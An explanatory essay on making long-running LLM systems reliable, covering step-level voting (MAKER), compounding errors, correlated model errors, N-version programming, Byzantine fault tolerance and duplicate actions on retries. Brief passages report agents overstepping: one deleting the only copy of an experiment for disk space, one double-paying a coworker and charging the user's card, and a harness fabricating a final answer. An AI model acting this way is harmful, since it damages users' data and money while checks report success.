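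By the same formula, voting fails when p is below one half and the wrong calls agree, because a larger lead then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. At p = 0.4 and k = 3, the right answer wins only 23% of the time. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a single step on which most calls make the same mistake can ruin the whole run.

### The run and its hardest step

The strategy determines the right answer at every step, so Meyerson and colleagues could test models on a random sample of steps before paying for the full run. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Of the commercial models they tested, it had by far the lowest projected cost, counting the votes each model would need, although o3-mini made fewer errors per step. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, gpt-4.1-mini got no step wrong both times.

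With k = 3, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The first three rounds of voting settled most steps, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each round. Step 10,241 took the longest, at 18 rounds.

At that step, disc 13 was alone on the middle peg and disc 2 was on top of the last peg. The prompt listed the discs on each peg from bottom to top. In the two wrong answers that kept the vote close, the model read the last peg's list from the wrong end, took disc 14 to be on top, and moved disc 13 there. Both answers contained the same illegal move, but one recorded disc 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end. The harness compared the positions as well as the move, so it counted them as different answers. A vote on the move alone would have counted them as the same answer.

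Nothing about this step seems unusual, and Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest. The formula does not account for these differences, because it treats each call as independent and each step as equally difficult. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between calls when a particular wording may be causing the error.

MAKER also depends more on its step-level checks than a network does. If TCP misses an error in a packet, the application's final check may still catch it. MAKER has no final check, so voting has to make every step correct as well as save work. A final check would be easy to add for this puzzle, since a program can replay the moves and test whether each is legal, but it could not replace the voting. If each step has a probability p = 0.999 of being correct and there is no voting, the chance of a perfect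 run is about 1 in 10^456, so a harness that only checked the finished solution and retried after each failure would practically never succeed.

### The cost of longer calls

Giving each call more than one step would reduce the number of calls, but according to Meyerson and colleagues the total cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call. This is because, as with the file, a single mistake spoils a call's whole list of steps, and the harness can count votes together only when entire lists match. In their model, the cost is proportional to 1/p^(m − 1), where p is the accuracy per step and m is the number of steps per call. At 99% accuracy, calls of 100 steps cost 2.7 times as much in total as single-step calls, and calls of 1,000 steps cost about 23,000 times as much.

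This is a strong argument against very long calls, but not always an argument for single-step calls. At 99.9% accuracy, ten-step calls cost less than 1% more than single-step calls under the same formula. The formula assumes that a call's cost is proportional to its number of steps, so it leaves out the cost of repeating the rules and strategy in every prompt. Ten steps per call might well be cheaper when the model is accurate and the instructions are long. Network designers face a similar choice about packet size, because every packet has to carry its own header.

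### What the puzzle made easy

Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves and gave the model a complete strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disc, the model should move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disc. They acknowledge that a short program could follow this rule. They chose the puzzle to test whether a system built from models can carry out clear instructions a million times, which is a different skill from working out the instructions.

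The state was also small, since each call needed only the positions of 20 discs and the previous move. The harness could compare answers exactly because each step had one correct move and one correct result. Much office work lacks these features. An edit like those in the DELEGATE-52 benchmark may depend on many pages of text, and two good results may differ in wording.

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models divide up the task as well. Some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved all the five-digit test problems and 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a step towards more general use, but multiplication has a single right answer and a standard way to break it into parts.

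### Repairing or discarding malformed answers

Some of the model's replies gave the answer in the wrong format, for example with a bracket missing. A harness can guess what the model meant, or discard the reply and ask again. The Internet has an old rule for similar cases, the robustness principle, which people usually quote as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept".

MAKER's developers compared two parsers (programs that extract data from text). The "repairing" parser looked for the last move and positions in a reply and added any missing closing bracket. The strict parser rejected every reply that did not match the required format. They ran both parsers on the first two votes on every step and counted the steps where both votes were wrong. If the errors had been independent, there would have been at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the harness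 accepted long replies, especially with the repairing parser. Discarding long and malformed replies removed some of these shared errors.

Bad formatting was often a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong too. In one reply, the model misread a peg, found three legal moves where the instructions said there should be one, and repeated the same arguments until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time). Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. These long replies were rare enough to have little effect on the average error rate. Discarding suspect replies helped more by removing errors that fell on the same steps, because those errors are the most likely to make a vote choose the wrong answer.

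The comparison does not isolate the effect of strict formatting, because the strict parser also checked whether the positions included each of the 20 discs exactly once, and the repairing parser did not. Some of the improvement may have come from this check, which works more like a checksum than a formatting rule.

Internet engineers have also reconsidered the robustness principle, for different reasons. The 1980 specification of IP advised programs to be "conservative in [their] sending behavior, and liberal in [their] receiving behavior" because people might interpret the specification differently. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, still supports designing software to survive faults and attacks. But it says that tolerating input the specification does not allow is no longer always best practice. When receivers accept a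 mistake, its author may never find out. Other programs then come to depend on the mistake, and new ones have to accept it too.

Thomson and Schinazi take their example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty optional field. The protocol allowed such messages, but client developers had to arrange theirs so that an empty field didn't come last. Thomson and Schinazi recommend reporting errors clearly, so that they get fixed, and updating the specification where it is unclear. This advice works only if people can update the software. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied so widely.

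Strictness helps MAKER within a single run because a malformed reply is more likely to contain a wrong answer. In network protocols, it helps over years, as developers correct their programs. Both cases support strictness, but neither is evidence for the other. In both, discarding bad input is different from guessing at its meaning. Under one later statement of the robustness principle, programs should silently discard faulty input when in doubt, which is close to what MAKER's strict parser does.

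Discarding a reply wastes little work in MAKER because each reply covers only one move. If the harness rejected 5% of replies, MAKER would need about 5% more of them. An agent that has worked for an hour shouldn't have to start again because of a missing bracket. Its harness could instead have a specific, tested rule for handling that fault. Thomson and Schinazi similarly allow that protocols can safely accept a wide range of inputs if the specification defines exactly how to handle them.

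### Do errors compound evenly?

In all these calculations, every step has the same chance of failure. The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and others have applied the same reasoning to single tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token output has only a 37% chance of being entirely right, and long outputs are almost certain to fail.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject this argument because tokens are not equally important or equally difficult. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. A mistake in one of these can send the rest of an answer in the wrong direction, while the others mostly follow from grammar and nearby words. They therefore give the two groups separate error rates:

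P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^(number of key tokens) × (1 − e_non)^(number of other tokens)

If only key tokens can go wrong, and each has a 1% chance of error, a 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens is right about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had that chance of error, the answer would be right 1 time in 23,000. But the decline is still exponential if key tokens always make up 9% of the text. A 2,000-token answer would have 180 of them, and its chance of being right would fall to 16%. The decline is slower than exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and say they have not fitted the resulting curves to data. They argue convincingly against a uniform error rate, but their case for what should replace it is much weaker.

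A similar dispute concerns whole tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that data on research and engineering tasks fit well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted a curve that let the failure rate change. For every model, the fitted rate fell as tasks got longer.

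The choice of curve makes a large difference when a user needs high reliability. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours. If its failure rate is constant, it would complete 99% of nine-minute tasks. If the rate declines, as Ord considers typical of AI agents, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. A third curve fits the data slightly better and puts the task length for 99% reliability at about 20 times the declining-rate figure. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

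But the failure rate may not fall within tasks at all. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 1% chance of failure at each step and half have a constant 10% chance. Average success is 63% for tasks of ten steps. A single constant rate that fits this figure would predict 39% for tasks of 20 steps, but the true average is 47%, because most of the successes come from the easier kind of task. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that these success curves, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

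Zhao tested this directly with chains of simple arithmetic in which a program could check every step. In the first experiment, the model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 problems eight times as a 24-step task and eight times as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. Three more experiments, one with a different model, also found that models got the same steps right less often when they were part of a longer task. For Qwen3-8B, almost all of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little came from asking for more steps. For the second model, the longer lists explained about half.

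Sinha and colleagues found another reason accuracy can fall. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, models became less accurate on later turns, even though they only had to add the next number correctly. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect.

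These experiments use artificial tasks and models that are no longer the strongest. But they suggest another reason for MAKER to use short calls, besides the lower cost of repeating one that fails. Each call sees a short prompt without the earlier replies, so a long task or a record of past mistakes can't lower its accuracy.

### Where errors enter long runs

An agent working on a real project usually can't forget its history after every step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had marked where each first went wrong. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

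When errors are clustered, more runs finish without a mistake than when the same number of errors are scattered. If the software figures applied to every run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. At that rate, 25% of 28-step runs would have no mistakes if errors were independent, compared with about 42% with the clustering. Some of the clustering may come from differences between tasks, since a step in a difficult task is more likely to be wrong whatever came before it.

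Agents also differed in how often they recovered. After a first mistake, software agents still solved the task 72% of the time, but terminal agents only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Software agents often overlooked their own mistakes, but a failed test or an error report from a crashed program exposed them. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

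In 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. Inspecting only that step is therefore a poor final check, and a harness needs to test the result itself. Even a good test of the result can miss damage the agent does during the run. In one case, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still recorded the task as solved.

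Checking every step of such runs is difficult because most steps have no exact test. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each run. The best result was finding it in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, for this job. Using Scout to choose among several attempts at each task raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. Like a checksum on a single link, Scout improved performance without guaranteeing the result.

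A smaller study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the missed errors could have been caught. It traced the fault to its origin in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where this could be measured, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. In some cases, an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind it.

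The harness caused some failures itself. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the harness received a clear error, which is an erasure, and turned it into a silent error by printing a final answer that no agent had produced.

A language model traced the faults in this study, and people have not yet checked its work systematically. In 59% of the runs that already had a human label, the model placed the fault within one step of that label, although the labels were made to answer a slightly different question. The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents notice contradictory evidence and recover.

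If the results hold up, they limit how much retrying one step can achieve. TCP can resend a lost packet on its own because the other packets do not depend on it. In an agent's run, later steps build on earlier ones, and the typical fault went unnoticed for two-thirds of the run, so everything built on it in the meantime may need replacing. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, which the restored agent would have followed again.

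## Voting among copies that make the same mistakes

Retrying requires a way to recognise a bad result. A system can instead mask errors by running several copies of a component on the same input and using the majority answer. This is attractive for work that has no good check, because nobody has to test the answer. The user also doesn't have to wait for another attempt.

Comparing two copies can detect an error but not mask it, because a disagreement doesn't show which copy is wrong. With three copies, the system can outvote one bad copy and keep working. Voting is of little use in TCP because, on a network that loses one packet in a hundred, resending the lost packets adds about 1% to the traffic, while sending everything three times adds 200%.

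Unlike retransmission with a good checksum, voting also requires the copies to fail on different inputs, or at least in different ways.

### Von Neumann's construction

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. In the simplest version, an engineer builds three copies of a network, gives them the same inputs and passes their outputs to a component that reports the majority result.

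Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three are wrong is:

Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

The component that takes the vote can fail too, with probability ε. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails:

(1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ)

With η = 5% and ε = 0.5%, the final output is wrong 1.2% of the time. Making three copies of this whole arrangement and voting again lowers the error rate to 0.54%. Further rounds cannot lower it below 0.5%, because the last voter itself fails that often.

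Tripling at every stage also becomes impractical, because a calculation 160 steps deep would need 3^160, or about 2 × 10^76, times as many parts. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. The bundle means yes if at least 93% of its wires are active and no if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and recombines them in small groups, which pushes a mostly active bundle closer to fully active and a mostly inactive one closer to fully inactive.

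Carrying each signal on a bundle of wires removes the limit set by the last component. When each part fails 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires fails about 3% of the time, and an operation on bundles of 10,000 fails less than once in a billion times. The method still requires a lot of hardware. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

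These results assume that each part fails independently of everything else in the machine. If the three copies in the simple version always failed together, Θ would equal η, and the vote would be wrong 5.45% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy. Von Neumann called it "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he did the calculations for the simpler case. He included the shuffling because he was worried about dependent failures, since errors that stay on the same wires can build up instead of cancelling out.

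It is plausible to assume that parts fail independently when they wear out physically. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this assumption does not carry over to mistakes in a program's design. Three copies of one program contain the same mistake from the start.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming was an attempt to make different versions of a program fail independently. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a vote. Designers were already relying on the idea in the 1980s, when the Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, which are movable surfaces on the wings, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much.

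Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for an anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

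Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

About half the mistakes that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program, and the shared mistakes affected programs from both universities. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. The programmers made the same mistake because this part of the problem was difficult,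 not because the specification was wrong.

The published counts also show roughly what a vote would have achieved. An average version failed on about 702 of the million tests. If a system used three versions picked at random, at least two would fail together on about 37. Independence predicts about one. A three-version system would therefore have been nearly 20 times as reliable as an average version, but more than 30 times less reliable than the theory promised. (The true figure may be somewhat better, since two programs that fail together do not always give the same wrong output.)

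Knight and Leveson objected to calculating a system's reliability as if its versions were independent. They had tested one small application, mostly with programmers who had little professional experience, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

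Cost was another obstacle, because writing N versions is about N times as expensive as writing one. Language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with the technique again.

### Independent samples of the same mistake

The easiest way to add a voter is to sample the same model again. This worked for MAKER, the system that solved the twenty-disc Towers of Hanoi. Its repeated samples were almost always right as well as nearly independent, and independence alone would not have been enough.

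Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Under MAKER's voting rule, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of selecting the right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%. This happens even though the samples are independent and the voting works as designed, because voting selects the model's most common answer, which here is wrong.

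The outcome depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If the same model spread its errors evenly over six wrong answers, each would have a probability of 0.1, and the right answer, with about 40% of the votes, would almost always win a vote among many copies. Voting can therefore work even when a model is usually wrong, as long as its errors are spread over enough different answers.

### Counting the effective voters

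When answers are numbers, a harness can average them, and the effect of shared errors is easy to calculate. Suppose n answers have errors with the same variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

An average of m independent answers would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

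m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, n answers count as n. With complete correlation, they count as one. For any value in between, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many answers the harness collects:

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | 3 answers | 10 answers | 30 answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
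| 0.591 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| 0.906 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The last two correlations are measurements. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 estimation problems, such as how much coffee the people at a conference drank. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

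Two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906, so 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. For two different models the correlation was 0.591, which would make one answer from each of 30 models equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

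Here too, a model's errors on a question were almost uncorrelated once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted its average error on that question and allowed for differences between runs. But averaging more answers doesn't remove the average error. If a model's answers cluster around ten million when the truth is one million, averaging them gives a more precise estimate of ten million. A tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones explained only about 17% of this shared error.

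Letting copies of a model discuss their answers did not help much either. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, while the error they shared hardly changed. A harness that treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would have assigned the answers much higher confidence without good reason. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, changed the error by about 1% at most.

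A mixed team of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams that each used copies of just one of the five. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures of the 15 models was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. These were fairly small models with their reasoning modes turned off, so the correlations between errors may be different for the leading models of late 2026.

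### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance, since two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time.

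A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5% alone. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was only about 75%, so it was a good choice for anyone who would otherwise have picked a model at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. The models' shared errors show in the gap between 84.3% and the roughly 98% that a majority would score if 15 models with 75% accuracy made independent errors.

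At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer but no vote can recover it. The figure is less impressive than it looks, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

Some of the hardest questions were hard for reasons that would affect any model, however it was built, so adding a sixteenth model would probably not have helped. Two were about a specific resolution that the models had not been given, and one was about a court ruling from after their training. On others, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific option. One question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

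### Pairs of models that accept the same falsehood

Two papers from 2025, Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike*, reported similar patterns on a larger scale. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), both papers found substantial correlations between models' errors, and these were stronger for more capable models. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may become worse at exposing those that remain.

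Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which two models judge whether a statement is true. If the models accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false statements and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false statement 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises this to 2.1%. At worst it could reach 5%, if the first model accepts every false statement that the second accepts.

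The experiment tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of statements. After the researchers adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes too readily, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false statements. If the models had made errors independently at the same rates, that figure would have been 9.3%. Correlation added the other 4.0 percentage points, so for these models low accuracy was a bigger problem than similarity.

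This helps explain why choosing models from different families made so little difference. The test used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models in the same family to 0.26 for models from different families, but joint acceptance of false statements only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, joint acceptance rose slightly. Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an engineer would learn far more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who made the models.

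Measuring the errors two models share normally requires knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without known answers, using pairs of statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, and the harness can establish this without checking the arithmetic. After the adjustment for yes-saying, this test detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the statements.

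The test misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a model to be more consistent would therefore make the test less useful without necessarily making the model more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify shared errors from the models' internal activity. It worked fairly well on the kind of data it was trained on, but much less well on new kinds.

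### Choosing models that differ

The best evidence that diversity helps comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They looked for a way to predict which models would fail together without testing them on the task itself. Their measure relies on the fact that a compression program can store two texts with similar structure in less space together than separately. They used it to compare the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then corrected for similarity that came only from the length of the responses and the characters they contained.

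Models with more distinct responses were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The rank correlation was modest, averaging −0.216 after controlling for the models' ability and for similarity in meaning, but it was negative on all ten.

They next used the measure to choose teams of five from more than 500,000 possibilities, and compared the 200 most diverse teams with other teams of equal ability. Under a majority vote, the results per 100 questions were:

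| Teams of five models | Right | Wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for diversity | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Equal ability | 71.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Diversity removed about one wrong answer in ten. This took very little work, since an engineer can run the prompts once and needs no answer key. But the gain is much smaller than it would be if the copies made errors independently. In von Neumann's example, a vote among only three copies removed three-quarters of the errors.

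Requiring four votes out of five did not increase the benefit. The diverse teams answered fewer questions under that rule and were no more accurate when they did answer. Tieman and Markou suspect there is little diversity to exploit, because developers use similar data and methods and may train their models on one another's outputs.

### Models as Byzantine components

Voting usually depends on a reliable voter to collect the answers. Byzantine fault tolerance removes this dependence by letting a group of computers agree on a result even when some of them behave arbitrarily. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes treating AI models the same way. Several models would receive the same input, and the system would act only on an output that enough of them support.

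To tolerate f faulty modules, the system needs at least 3f + 1 modules in total, and it accepts an output once 2f + 1 support it. For one fault, that means four modules and three votes. Any two groups of three out of four share at least two modules, and at most one module is faulty, so at least one of the shared modules is correct. Since a correct module supports only one output, the two groups cannot have accepted different ones.

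Three modules would be too few. The system can't wait for all three votes, because the faulty module may never reply, so it would have to act on two. Two different pairs of modules have only one module in common. If that shared module is faulty, it can vote for a different output in each pair, and the two correct modules may act on different decisions.

The protocol guarantees that correct modules eventually decide and that they all decide on the same output, but not that the output is right. This hardly matters for a replicated database, because a correct server is one that follows its program, and the program determines the right result. A language model, however, can run exactly as its developers intended and still misread a contract. To guarantee a right answer, one has to count every wrong model as faulty, which makes f a limit on how many models are wrong at the same time.

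Shared training can cause more simultaneous errors than that limit allows. Suppose each of four modules is wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong on 1.4% of inputs, exceeding the limit of one. With seven modules, which can tolerate two faults, errors exceed the limit on only 0.4% of inputs. But if 4% of inputs mislead every module, errors exceed the limit on at least 4% of inputs, however many modules there are.

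In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, five modules in a self-driving car detect an object on the road. Four classify it as a plastic bag, one classifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. The object in their example is a bag, so the vote prevents an unnecessary stop. If it were a person, the same protocol would overrule the only module that was right, and the votes would look the same in both cases. A designer can let fewer votes trigger the brakes, as deVadoss and Artzt discuss, but then one or two faulty modules can stop the car.

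The paper notes that identical modules may all make the same mistake, and that modules with a shared bias could "consistently agree on a bad decision". It recommends design diversity, using models with different architectures, training data and hardware, ideally from different suppliers. It also suggests adding something completely different, such as a simple rule-based system. Its example is the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup.

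This advice is sensible, but it does not restore the guarantee. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes, and mixing language models produced only small gains in the experiments. An engineer who adopts the design would have to measure how often the chosen modules fail together, because the protocol does not provide that number.

Varying what the modules can observe may help more than varying how they are built. In the car, deVadoss and Artzt would have some modules use cameras and others radar, so that a blinded camera would not affect them all. A language-model system could similarly give its modules different sources. On the Colombian questions about a missing resolution, one model with a copy of the document would have been more useful than any number of models answering from memory, but a simple majority vote would still have overruled it.

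## Retries that act on the world: duplicates and records

When a harness rejects a model's answer and requests another, the failed attempt wastes only time and computing. An agent that can charge cards or send emails may change something outside the conversation, and a retry may repeat the change. TCP avoids this problem because the receiver uses sequence numbers to discard duplicate data before it reaches an application.

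*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers through the payment app Venmo. A planted fault made the first payment go through but return a server error. In one run, the agent looked up its past payments, found the $200 payment and went on to the other seven coworkers. In another, it started again from the first coworker, who received $400 in total. The extra payment emptied the account, so the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. Both runs passed all eleven automatic checks, which covered who received money and the size of each payment, but not the number of payments.

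The agent gets the same error message whether or not the payment has gone through, but should retry only if it hasn't.

### Requests that look new

Saltzer and colleagues argued in 1984 that applications need their own way to suppress duplicate requests, even if the network already discards duplicates. A network may deliver a message twice because of its own timeouts and retries, and it can be designed to discard the extra copy. But applications retry too. A person who gets no response from a remote computer may log in again, or a program may repeat a request because it concludes that another machine has crashed, when the reply was only late. The network treats each retry as a new message. Only the application can detect that the two requests are the same, and its method for suppressing duplicates can also handle any that the network creates.

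"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" applies this reasoning to a storage system called SWALLOW. Every write request named an object and a version, which was enough for the storage server to detect a repeat. A repeated read only produced a second reply, which the requester could throw away. The network protocol therefore did not need to suppress duplicates.

TCP's acknowledgements, like the ARPANET's delivery notices, show only that data arrived, but the sender needs the receiving program to report whether it acted on the request. Some applications can do without this report if the receiving computer takes responsibility for acting on every message it accepts. That isn't enough when the program may refuse the request, or when the action should happen only if another one elsewhere succeeds, such as booking a hotel only if the flight is available.

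An "I did it" can get lost as well. The Venmo agent was in this position, with a completed payment and no confirmation.

### Fate-sharing and the agent's record

To retry safely, a system needs a record of what it has sent and what the receiver has confirmed. TCP keeps this record for packets, along with how much more data the receiver will accept. If routers held this record, the network would have to keep copies on several machines in case one failed.

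Clark gives two reasons for preferring fate-sharing, which keeps the record in the computer that is using the connection. First, fate-sharing survives any number of failures inside the network, while replication can survive only a limited number, fewer than the number of copies. The record is lost only if the computer using it is lost, which would end the conversation anyway. Second, fate-sharing is much easier to build. However, it requires more trust in that computer, because routers hold no essential record of the exchange and cannot make up for mistakes in the computer's software for numbering and acknowledging data.

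This reasoning does not fully apply to an agent, because a payment remains in effect after the program that ordered it stops. If the harness crashes just after the bank moves the money, whoever restarts the agent needs the record that was lost in the crash.

An agent can also resume work after losing its record of what it did. Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a user can return to an earlier point and try again. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent orders the transfer again with a new transaction number. The bank has no record of that number, so it pays again, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Turning off random sampling in the model does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output.

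Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but does not reverse transactions the bank has already processed. In TCP's terms, the sender has lost its record of which packets it sent and has assigned new sequence numbers to the same data.

### Why checking first can fail

The careful Venmo run suggests a simple rule of checking whether the first attempt worked before making a second. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that this rule cannot always prevent duplicates. It can fail when the first request is late rather than lost, because the request may arrive after the check.

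Suppose an agent orders a payment and the call times out. There are two possibilities:

- **Lost:** the request will never take effect.
- **Late:** the request is waiting in a queue and will take effect after a further delay δ.

The agent can act only on what it observes, and at first it observes the same thing whether the request was lost or late, which is a timeout followed by checks that find no payment. Suppose the agent follows a policy that always completes the task within a time T if the request was lost. It can do this only by ordering the payment again before T. Now suppose the request was late and δ is longer than T. The agent observes the same things as it would if the request had been lost, so it orders the payment again at the same time. The first request then takes effect too, and the customer pays twice.

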